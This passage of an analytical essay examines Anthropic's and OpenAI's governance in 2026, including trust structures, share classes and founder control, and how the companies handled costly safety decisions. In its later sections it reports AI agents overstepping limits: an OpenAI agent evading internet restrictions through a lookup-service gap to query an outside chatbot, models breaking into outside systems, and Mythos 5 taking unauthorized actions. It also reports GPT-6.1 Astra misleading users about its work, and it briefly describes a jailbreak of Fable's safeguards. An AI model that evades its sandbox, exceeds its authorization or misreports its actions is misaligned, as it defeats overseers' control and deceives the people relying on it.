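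Their preferred protection is to let investors remove the guardians, as a large enough majority of stockholders can at Anthropic. They acknowledge that this would also make guardians less able to protect the public. At OpenAI, investors can't remove the Foundation's directors, so a board that resisted them over a dangerous model could remain in office as long as it retained OpenAI's staff.

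## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and a founders' controlling share

When Fried and Reiter described Anthropic's design in May 2026, a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule the company's guardians. Anthropic changed the terms before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Its seven co-founders now jointly control one share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions. Ending the trust that elects most of the directors requires all seven to agree.

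### The trust that Anthropic designed in 2023

Anthropic thought PBC status was too weak on its own. When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that the status lets directors consider the public but gives them little incentive to, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The company expected AI to cause very large harm to people who have no contract with the company. A business customer that dislikes a model's risks can ask for a lower price or buy elsewhere, but a town that might lose electricity because of the model can't do either.

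Anthropic created a trust with five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though the company chose the first five. Three of the lawyers who designed the trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees must also consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments.

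The trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim rather than to manage money for named people. Its aim copies the company's, so the trustees must see that Anthropic balances the same three interests its directors must weigh. The trustees have no financial interest of their own, but their mandate is weaker than that of OpenAI's safety committee because the committee may consider only the mission.

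The trustees also have no vote on releasing a model, whereas OpenAI's committee could halt a release. If Anthropic planned to release the power-grid model, the trustees could ask for the test results, argue with the managers and, as a last resort, replace directors with people who would vote for a delay. The company must give them the information they reasonably need, but it can withhold information to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

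The trust was to gain power in stages, electing one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic's 2024 charter set the last stage for May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reported from the charter that this stage would arrive in November 2024.

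The trust was slow to use its new rights. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the trust's majority to April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined a board that had grown to seven. Kreps resigned the next month, so the trust's directors outnumbered the others for only a few weeks.

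His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Because the trust had left it empty, only three of the six remaining directors had been elected by the trust. The charter then in force let Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a founder, break a tie.

### The failsafe before the listing

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to undo it. Its 2023 announcement said that "failsafe" provisions let a large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, but didn't say how large a majority was needed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from AI Lab Watch, objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

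AI Lab Watch then found thresholds in the 2024 charter. From November 2025, stockholders could approve a change to the trust's rights in either of two ways:

- Holders of 85% of the general voting power agreed.
- Three groups agreed separately: holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the preferred stock from the first large funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

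Until then the first route required 75%, and the second required a bare majority of each group. Both routes also required approval from three-quarters of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so weakening the trust would have required votes from at least two of the three directors it could elect.

Outside investors could not easily have used this failsafe against the founders. On the first route, they would have had to reach 85% without the founders, who together held about a quarter of the Class A stock just before the listing, according to figures in the Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The second route directly required the founders' stock, and investors in the first large round, led by Jaan Tallinn, could also block it by themselves.

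Besides the charter, the arrangement includes a trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. According to the lawyers' account, the company and some large, long-standing stockholders could "enforce" the trust, which AI Lab Watch feared was a loophole. In a later comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, its author relayed an independent reader's view that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules.

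As loops read the charter, by September 2026 it contained no way to override the trust without the trust's consent, so any remaining failsafe had to be in the trust agreement. loops wanted Anthropic to publish that agreement and a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can elect.

### Five classes of stock

In its S-1 registration statement of October 2026, Anthropic calls its structure "novel". The structure separates the right to profits from the right to vote.

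| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
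| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has no votes. If they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes Class A stock, which does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received nearly 847 million Class N shares, or roughly a twentieth of the company. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83.

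Class F is unusual because its power doesn't depend on how much other stock the founders own. At many technology companies, founders hold shares with extra votes and lose power as they sell them. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's founders could each give away 98% of their stock and keep their say over the controlling share. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute that share's power either. Class F is a variation on a common practice, as 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

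Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through Class A shares. Together with the Class F shares, this gives the seven founders about 61% of the votes on general matters, although they own only about 13% of the outstanding stock. According to the prospectus, Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

The founders direct Class F by majority, with one vote each. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. Seven founders will always produce a majority if each votes yes or no, but six could tie. Investors could then decide the question, though the founders' own Class A shares would also count.

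### Who fills the seven board seats

Before the listing, three groups of stockholders elected directors. Now power lies with the trust and with the founders, who control the general stockholder vote.

| Directors in early October 2026 | Who elected them | Who fills the seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | Stockholders in a general vote, where Class F has 50.1% |
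| Yasmin Razavi | Voting preferred stockholders | Stockholders in a general vote, where Class F has 50.1% |
| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat | The trust | The trust, which needs the nominating committee's consent for one of the four |

Venture investors lost the most in this change. Razavi, of Spark Capital, held a board seat that only preferred stockholders could fill. Those investors now vote alongside the public, and the founders can outvote both groups combined. Investors who want a model released sooner can complain or sell their stock, but they can't elect a director who agrees with them.

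The nominating committee could deny the trust its majority by withholding consent. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. If the committee refused every candidate for that seat, the trust would have three directors and the founders could elect the other three.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects a nominating committee of independent directors but exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust's power over the board has therefore allowed a founder to join the committee that helps choose directors.

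The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust chose both, so it can replace either. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could elect directors who would.

Unlike the trustees, the directors the trust elects may own Anthropic stock and so have a financial interest in the company. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, held 9,410 restricted stock units before the listing, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. The Financial Express also reports that a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering, and describes a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. These amounts are tiny compared with the founders' stakes, and Hastings can't take back money in the charitable fund.

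### Who can override the trust now

NPR reports that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of stockholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz describes the danger as the founders and employees together overruling the trust. The two accounts are consistent if employees' Class E stock, which exists only for limited matters, counts in the vote. It is less clear whether Class F stock also counts. If it does, the seven founders have a majority without the employees when they all agree.

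The new failsafe moves power from investors to founders. Outsiders with 85% of the old voting power could, at least on paper, have approved a change to the trust's rights. Now even a unanimous vote of outside investors would fail if one founder objected. The founders also need a stockholder vote to act, but they and their staff may be able to win that vote without any outside investor's support.

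Suppose the founders want to release the power-grid model and the trust's directors want to delay it for six months. If all four of the trust's seats were filled, its directors would win four votes to three. If one seat were empty, the board would split three to three, and the chief executive would break the tie in favor of release, provided the tie-breaking rule in September's charter still applied. If the founders lost, they could try to dissolve the trust, but organizing a vote at a listed company normally takes weeks.

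Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard legal scholar who doubted in 2023 that any such structure could restrain the profit motive, told NPR that the founders and employees could ally to neutralize the trustees in a similar fight, over holding back a model for more tests. Trustees who know this might avoid the fight by electing directors whom the founders like, and outsiders would never see that the threat of an override had influenced the choice.

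All seven founders would have to agree, though, so any one of them could save the trust by siding with the trustees. Each has a public reputation for caring about safety. But the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, as The Straits Times notes, so a split would be out of character.

To end Anthropic's PBC status, the board must first propose the change, and Delaware's default rule then requires a majority of shareholder votes. The founders hold that majority, and the trust can elect most of the board. Investors who disliked the public benefit would therefore need the support of both the founders and some of the trust's directors. This structure protects the status far better than the statute alone does.

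### When the founders leave

Class F expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full voting power, so if only three founders were left, any two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes, even if they had given away nearly all their stock.

Employees' Class E stock expires at the same time, according to Mowshowitz. Class A holders would then control general stockholder votes for the first time, including votes for the directors the trust doesn't elect. But The Standard reports that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Under such a plan, stockholders normally vote on only one group a year. Companies once widely adopted these plans to slow hostile takeovers.

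Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would keep electing most of the board. An investor who bought every Class A share still could not choose a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. Nobody outside the trust would elect the people with the most power over the company, which is what Fried and Reiter fear.

The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone outside the trust. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but, as at any other PBC, hardly anyone could enforce their duty to balance three interests.

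### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic describes the balancing requirement on the first page of its S-1, so buyers can't complain later that the company hid its structure. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in the filing that its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, even when this hurts stockholders in the near term.

The prospectus also warns that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may have different interests from other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarizes CNBC's reporting. Their votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. The structure could also make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors.

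Such warnings protect the company because, if Anthropic delays a model and the stock falls, an investor will find it hard to argue in court that the possibility came as a surprise. But warning that the board may give up profits doesn't oblige the board to do so, and the warnings would be just as accurate if Anthropic released every model on schedule for the next ten years.

Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the document makes Anthropic look like a more ordinary company. In his view, it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He writes that it mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and tells investors that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless its AI can help build better AI. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down its most advanced work only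 if the whole industry does.

Dario Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. He told the audience at Nasdaq that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. The lawyers who wrote the prospectus had to list everything that could go wrong for a buyer, so a promise to accept losses would have been out of place there. Still, the S-1 contains little that would help anyone hold Anthropic to Amodei's promise.

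### The case for founder control and the case against it

In its prospectus, Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also had a practical reason to give them a special share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the founders had divided their stock almost equally, which would have limited their voting power once the public bought in. Without Class F, they would have had about 22% of the Class A vote, and other investors could have replaced the directors whom the trust doesn't elect and approved a takeover offer that the board had agreed to.

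Spreading the controlling share among seven founders also makes it harder for one person to dominate. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other stockholders alone, whereas Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him. This helps guard against one person's bad judgment, but less against a mistake all seven share, which they could make because they have worked together for years and left the same employer over similar concerns.

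Reuters Breakingviews' *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026), a commentary in Greek translation, accepts that the founders' commitment looks sincere but objects that they largely decide what is good for humanity and are as fallible as anyone else. It cites Anthropic's stated concern for the welfare of its model, Claude, as one aim that could conflict with serving people.

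#### Whether investors should have kept an override

Fried and Reiter would have preferred investors to hold the check. They trace mission guardians to three beliefs: that a company should partly serve society, that directors chosen by investors can't be trusted to do this, and that guardians can be. They doubt the third because guardians are "agents without principals", people who act for others but answer to nobody.

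A high threshold for the override partly solves this problem. A supermajority of investors would rarely agree to remove guardians over one delayed model, so the guardians could still act on ordinary safety concerns. They would risk removal only if they did something nearly all investors thought disastrous, on the scale of the Ben & Jerry's dispute or worse.

Investors could also agree to override the trustees when the trustees were right. If the directors elected by the trust concluded that Anthropic should stop training more powerful models for two years, nearly every investor might call that disastrous, and the people the pause protected would have no vote. An override protects investors from reckless trustees by making the trustees weakest in disputes where the most money is at stake, which are the disputes Anthropic said it created the trust to handle.

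Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on June 1, 2026, as Fortune reported, soon after Fried and Reiter's paper appeared. The final terms gave outside investors less protection than Fried and Reiter recommend. Investors get some indirect protection from the founders, who would lose billions of dollars if the trust wrecked the company and could lead an effort to dissolve the trust. Investors lose this protection if the founders and the trustees agree on something that costs investors a great deal.

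#### Whether the trustees know enough about AI

Mowshowitz, by contrast, worries that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership is evidence for his view. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center to work on AI safety. Christiano left in April 2024, a few months after Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, also left.

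Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty.

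Some of the trustees' experience is relevant. Bernanke has handled a crisis in which private companies' risks fell on the public. Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. But none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the S-1 lists that among their fields of expertise. If the founders and a safety researcher disagreed about a test result, the trustees would have to rely heavily on other people's judgment.

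Turnover adds to the problem. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert in law and international affairs, had joined the trust, but he was not among the trustees in October. Trustees who serve one-year terms and often leave have little time to learn how the company works, while the founders have been there since the start.

### Whose money is at stake

Outside investors have very little power to make Anthropic put profit first. The founders and staff have much more, and they also own a lot of stock. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

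A single delay would hardly affect the founders or employees. If six weeks of lost sales reduced the company's value by $2 billion, a founder's stake would fall by about $36 million and the average employee's by about $80,000. But if a run of delays persuaded investors that Anthropic had lost its lead, and the stock fell by a fifth, each founder would lose $4 billion and the average employee almost $9 million. The argument for having trustees is that they would lose no money.

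Tallarita told NPR that a falling share price would give investors reasons to press the company, even without votes. Many of the staff are now multimillionaires, and Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, worries that their wealth will raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". But someone with $44 million can afford to resign over a dangerous release, while an employee whose fortune depends on a future listing may feel unable to leave.

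Charitable pledges reduce the founders' conflict of interest. Each has promised to give away 80% of his or her stock and would keep about $4 billion. Mowshowitz reports that employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most influence over the trust should therefore be those who plan to give away the most. This weakens Tallarita's account of staff overruling the trustees to protect their own wealth.

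But a donor can want a high share price too. If an employee has pledged $10 million in stock to fight malaria, a 20% fall in the share price means $2 million less for mosquito nets. A founder could sincerely believe that releasing a model early would fund enough good to outweigh the harm the model might do. The pledges make greed a less likely motive for a release, but donors still have a reason to care about the stock, much as OpenAI's Foundation gains when its company prospers.

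Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders were aligned when Anthropic held back a model named Mythos earlier in 2026, and that the company believed at the time that it was ahead of its competitors. The trust has not yet faced a public dispute in which the founders want to release a model, a competitor is ahead, and employees' wealth is falling.

The share classes don't protect Anthropic from financial pressure created by its contracts with suppliers. Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N stock, but Anthropic has agreed to buy about $110 billion of computing from Amazon and $111 billion from Google, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, its cloud agreements total around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. That is between $45 billion and $64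 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at a little over $67 billion a year in the third quarter. Anthropic's cash would cover the bills if it delayed a model's release by six months. After several such delays, the founders and the trust's directors might have to choose between releasing a model they had doubts about and asking investors for more money.

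## What the companies did when safety was costly

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each kept a powerful model from the public and stopped some training for weeks at a time. Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause and ended up in court over the limits it set on military use. For each decision, we can ask what it cost, who made it, whether the company cited its public benefit, and whether an ordinary corporation has done the same. Some answers are missing because neither company publishes its board minutes or says how much revenue it lost from a delay.

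### Keeping Mythos from the public

Anthropic's Mythos is the closest real case to the hypothetical power-grid model. It could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, reportedly including some that human researchers had missed for decades. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *License To Model* (2026), Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. The company gave it only to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies. In June, it publicly released Fable 5, essentially the same model with extra safeguards.

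Anthropic lost about two months of general sales by waiting, and it has not put a figure on the loss. It believed at the time that it was ahead of its competitors, so it risked losing few customers. The restriction may even have advertised the model to the companies most likely to buy it.

Fable's safeguards had a more visible commercial cost. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found them too broad. It had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to catch people trying to get around the safeguards, a change that "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists the data rule and some unpopular models among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months.

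Anthropic cited the danger of misuse as its reason for the restriction, and there is no public sign that anyone relied on the balancing requirement. Some ordinary corporations have given the same reason. In 2022 Google announced an image generator, Imagen, but withheld the code and any public demonstration because people might misuse it. Meta did much the same in 2023 with Voicebox, which could imitate voices. Neither company depended on selling such models, so they gave up less than Anthropic did.

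### Refusing the Department of War

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can drive away federal agencies and their contractors. Mondaq reports that litigation over the designation was ongoing in July 2026.

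Taking this position publicly cost the company business, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. It didn't deter investors, since the company's value kept rising. The company also benefited because some of its staff and customers presumably approved.

PBC status makes it easier for directors to defend such a refusal, but it doesn't require them to refuse. A board could refuse on the grounds that developing AI "responsibly" rules out automated killing, or sign the contract on the grounds that a well-armed democracy is good for humanity in the long term.

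Ordinary corporations can also turn down military work. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025. Anthropic has kept to its limits under much heavier government pressure, but so far for a shorter time.

### A withdrawal the government ordered

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that people could get around its safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. When that failed, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter arrived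 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and according to Mondaq the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic obeyed but disagreed. It had been shown evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The trick was to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could do this without any trick, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior official's view that the company's reaction to the concerns had damaged the government's trust.

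The order may not have made anyone safer. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* cites Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and thinks the information Fable gave out is far more useful to defenders than to attackers. But officials got what they wanted, because by July 1 Anthropic had agreed to block some cybersecurity questions and send them to a weaker model, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Officials let selected partners use Mythos again on June 26 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*) and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would return on July 1.

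Of the decisions made in 2026, this one best shows the difference between a duty and an order. When officials asked Anthropic to give up revenue for safety, it weighed the evidence and declined. Its directors were entitled to decline and may have been right about the jailbreak. The government could then overrule them within hours, without proving that they had breached their duty to balance competing interests.

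The US government could have done the same to an ordinary corporation. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such compulsion is powerful but unpredictable. Reddie considers it unsettled whether export law, written for goods and technical data, covers a model that stays on American computers while foreigners use it over the internet.

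Amazon did not fit the usual picture of investors who push for speed. It owns a large stake in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Fable became unavailable, yet its chief executive raised the alarm. A person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon may also have cared more about its own customers and its relations with the government than about 19 days of Anthropic's sales.

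### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of any AI company, in September 2023. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

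In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed this promise, for three stated reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable intelligence agencies was "currently not possible".

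An executive put the commercial argument more bluntly, telling *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a model in only two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

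- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. A delay would cost the most in that situation, and stockholders would object to it most strongly. In April Anthropic added to the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In November it disclosed in an amended S-1 that it had reached the threshold for highly capable models, based on what it expected from future models, so these conditions are no longer remote.

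Neither promise would cover the power-grid model unless it was also highly capable in this sense. The company could still hold it back, as it did with Mythos, but it would have to make a new decision to do so.

#### Who approved the change

Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for it propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can therefore advise on changes but cannot veto them. At the time of the rewrite, they had not yet elected a majority of the board. A later revision gave them better information about dangers by letting them request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

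Anthropic cited the public benefit as a reason for loosening the promise. It argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, they would "lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". A court would almost certainly accept that as a rational judgment under the safe harbor for PBC directors.

The argument may well be correct, but Anthropic concedes in the same document that the situation in question, in which one company pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had also met the safeguards required until then at what it called reasonable cost, and it removed the most expensive promise in its framework before having to keep it.

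### The training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported two incidents of its own. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Both companies then stopped some of their training.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company suspended its staff's access to a model that worked on long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. Later, on August 7, OpenAI found that another model, the upcoming Astra, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Its safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risks before.

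Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

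Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Those engineers would otherwise have been working on products to sell, so the move gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic was willing to spend.

#### The second pause at OpenAI

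On September 20 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent found a gap in the service that looks up web addresses, used it to reach an outside chatbot, and sent 18 questions about its task. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

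OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1 and permanently abandoned the model involved. It gave a technical reason, saying its argument that the training was safe had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet.

OpenAI mentioned its mission in August, when it explained why research on controlling AI was important to it. It didn't mention the rule in its charter that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, or say whether the Foundation's safety committee had ordered either pause. The rule may have influenced the decisions in private. But any company would have reason to stop and investigate after its models broke into another company's computers, whatever its legal status.

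Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a model Meta was developing had also hacked an outside system, after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. When Anthropic announced its pause in early September, Nolan described the company as only the second leading developer to disclose one. So two PBCs had disclosed pauses, while Meta, an ordinary corporation with a similar incident, had not. The comparison is only partial, because Meta could blame its contractor and might have paused without telling anyone.

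### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model could finish difficult tasks without help, but that in tests it had become more likely to mislead users about what it had done and to go beyond its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up too easily.

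The timing made this expensive, because Anthropic had released a new version of its Opus model the week before. A month later, Mowshowitz judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next one appeared. OpenAI had also briefly paused training that month, but analysts cited in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) still thought no leading developer would slow down if that gave competitors an advantage. OpenAI's successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by early December.

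Researchers' concerns led to the decision, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CNA reports the cancellation directly after describing the charter rule on considering only the mission, but gives no evidence that the rule led to the cancellation. There was also a good commercial reason to cancel, because a business that lets an AI agent use its files and accounts won't want one that exceeds its instructions and then misleads people about it.

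The table sets out what is known about each decision.

| Decision | Known cost | Who decided | Was the public benefit cited? | Has an ordinary corporation done the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | About two months of general sales | Anthropic | Not as a legal duty | Google and Meta withheld models that mattered less to their business |
| Anthropic limits military uses, 2026 | Government business, and a supply-chain-risk label | Anthropic | Not known | Google gave up a drone contract in 2018 |
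| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | None; it avoided a possible future cost | The board, consulting the trust | Yes, in favor of the change | No other company had made the promise so early |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to July 1, 2026 | 19 days of sales | The US government | No | An order would bind any company |
| Training pauses at both companies, summer 2026 | Two weeks at OpenAI and several at Anthropic | The companies | OpenAI mentioned its mission | None had disclosed one by early September |
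| OpenAI's second pause, to October 1, 2026 | 11 days, and one abandoned model | OpenAI | No | Not known |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An October launch | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | No | Not known |

### Google, Meta and xAI

Safety frameworks are common among companies of every legal form. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, reports that 11 companies followed Anthropic in adopting one. Anthropic says Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary corporation, did so within months. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025.

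The timing is evidence against the idea that PBC status produces these frameworks. OpenAI first published its framework in 2023, two years before it became a PBC, and the slowdown of August 2026 followed from that document. xAI published no framework during its 13 months as a benefit corporation and released its first draft nine months after dropping the status.

Companies' decisions about releasing model weights don't closely follow their legal form either. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so it could never withdraw them. xAI did the same with its first Grok model in March 2024, when it was still a benefit corporation. That model was too weak to be very dangerous, and xAI could have argued that openness itself benefits the public. Google has mostly kept its strongest models on its own computers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, which is also how all three charge for them.

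The Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers eight developers, two of which, Anthropic and OpenAI, are PBCs. If exactly two of the eight had paused training, the probability that they would be the two PBCs by chance alone would be 1 in 28. A pause by only those two would therefore look like fairly good evidence that the status matters.

But these two companies also had some of the most capable models and the most serious known incidents. They share a history too, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies were started by people who were worried about AI before it made any money. An outsider can't separate the effect of the legal form from the effects of these other factors. Three of the other six developers are Chinese and might not announce a pause if they made one.

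A better comparison would need an ordinary corporation with an equally dangerous model, an equally worrying test result and a competitor just as close behind, and nobody has found one. With eight companies, we could detect a very large effect, such as PBCs regularly giving up a year's revenue, and there is no sign of that. We can't rule out that PBC status sometimes changes a close decision.

### What else could explain the decisions

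*The founders' beliefs* fit the Mythos restriction and the Department of War dispute best. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most dangerous models two days before the government's order. Such a requirement would bind his own company too. He and two other co-founders also signed an open letter that summer asking the government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

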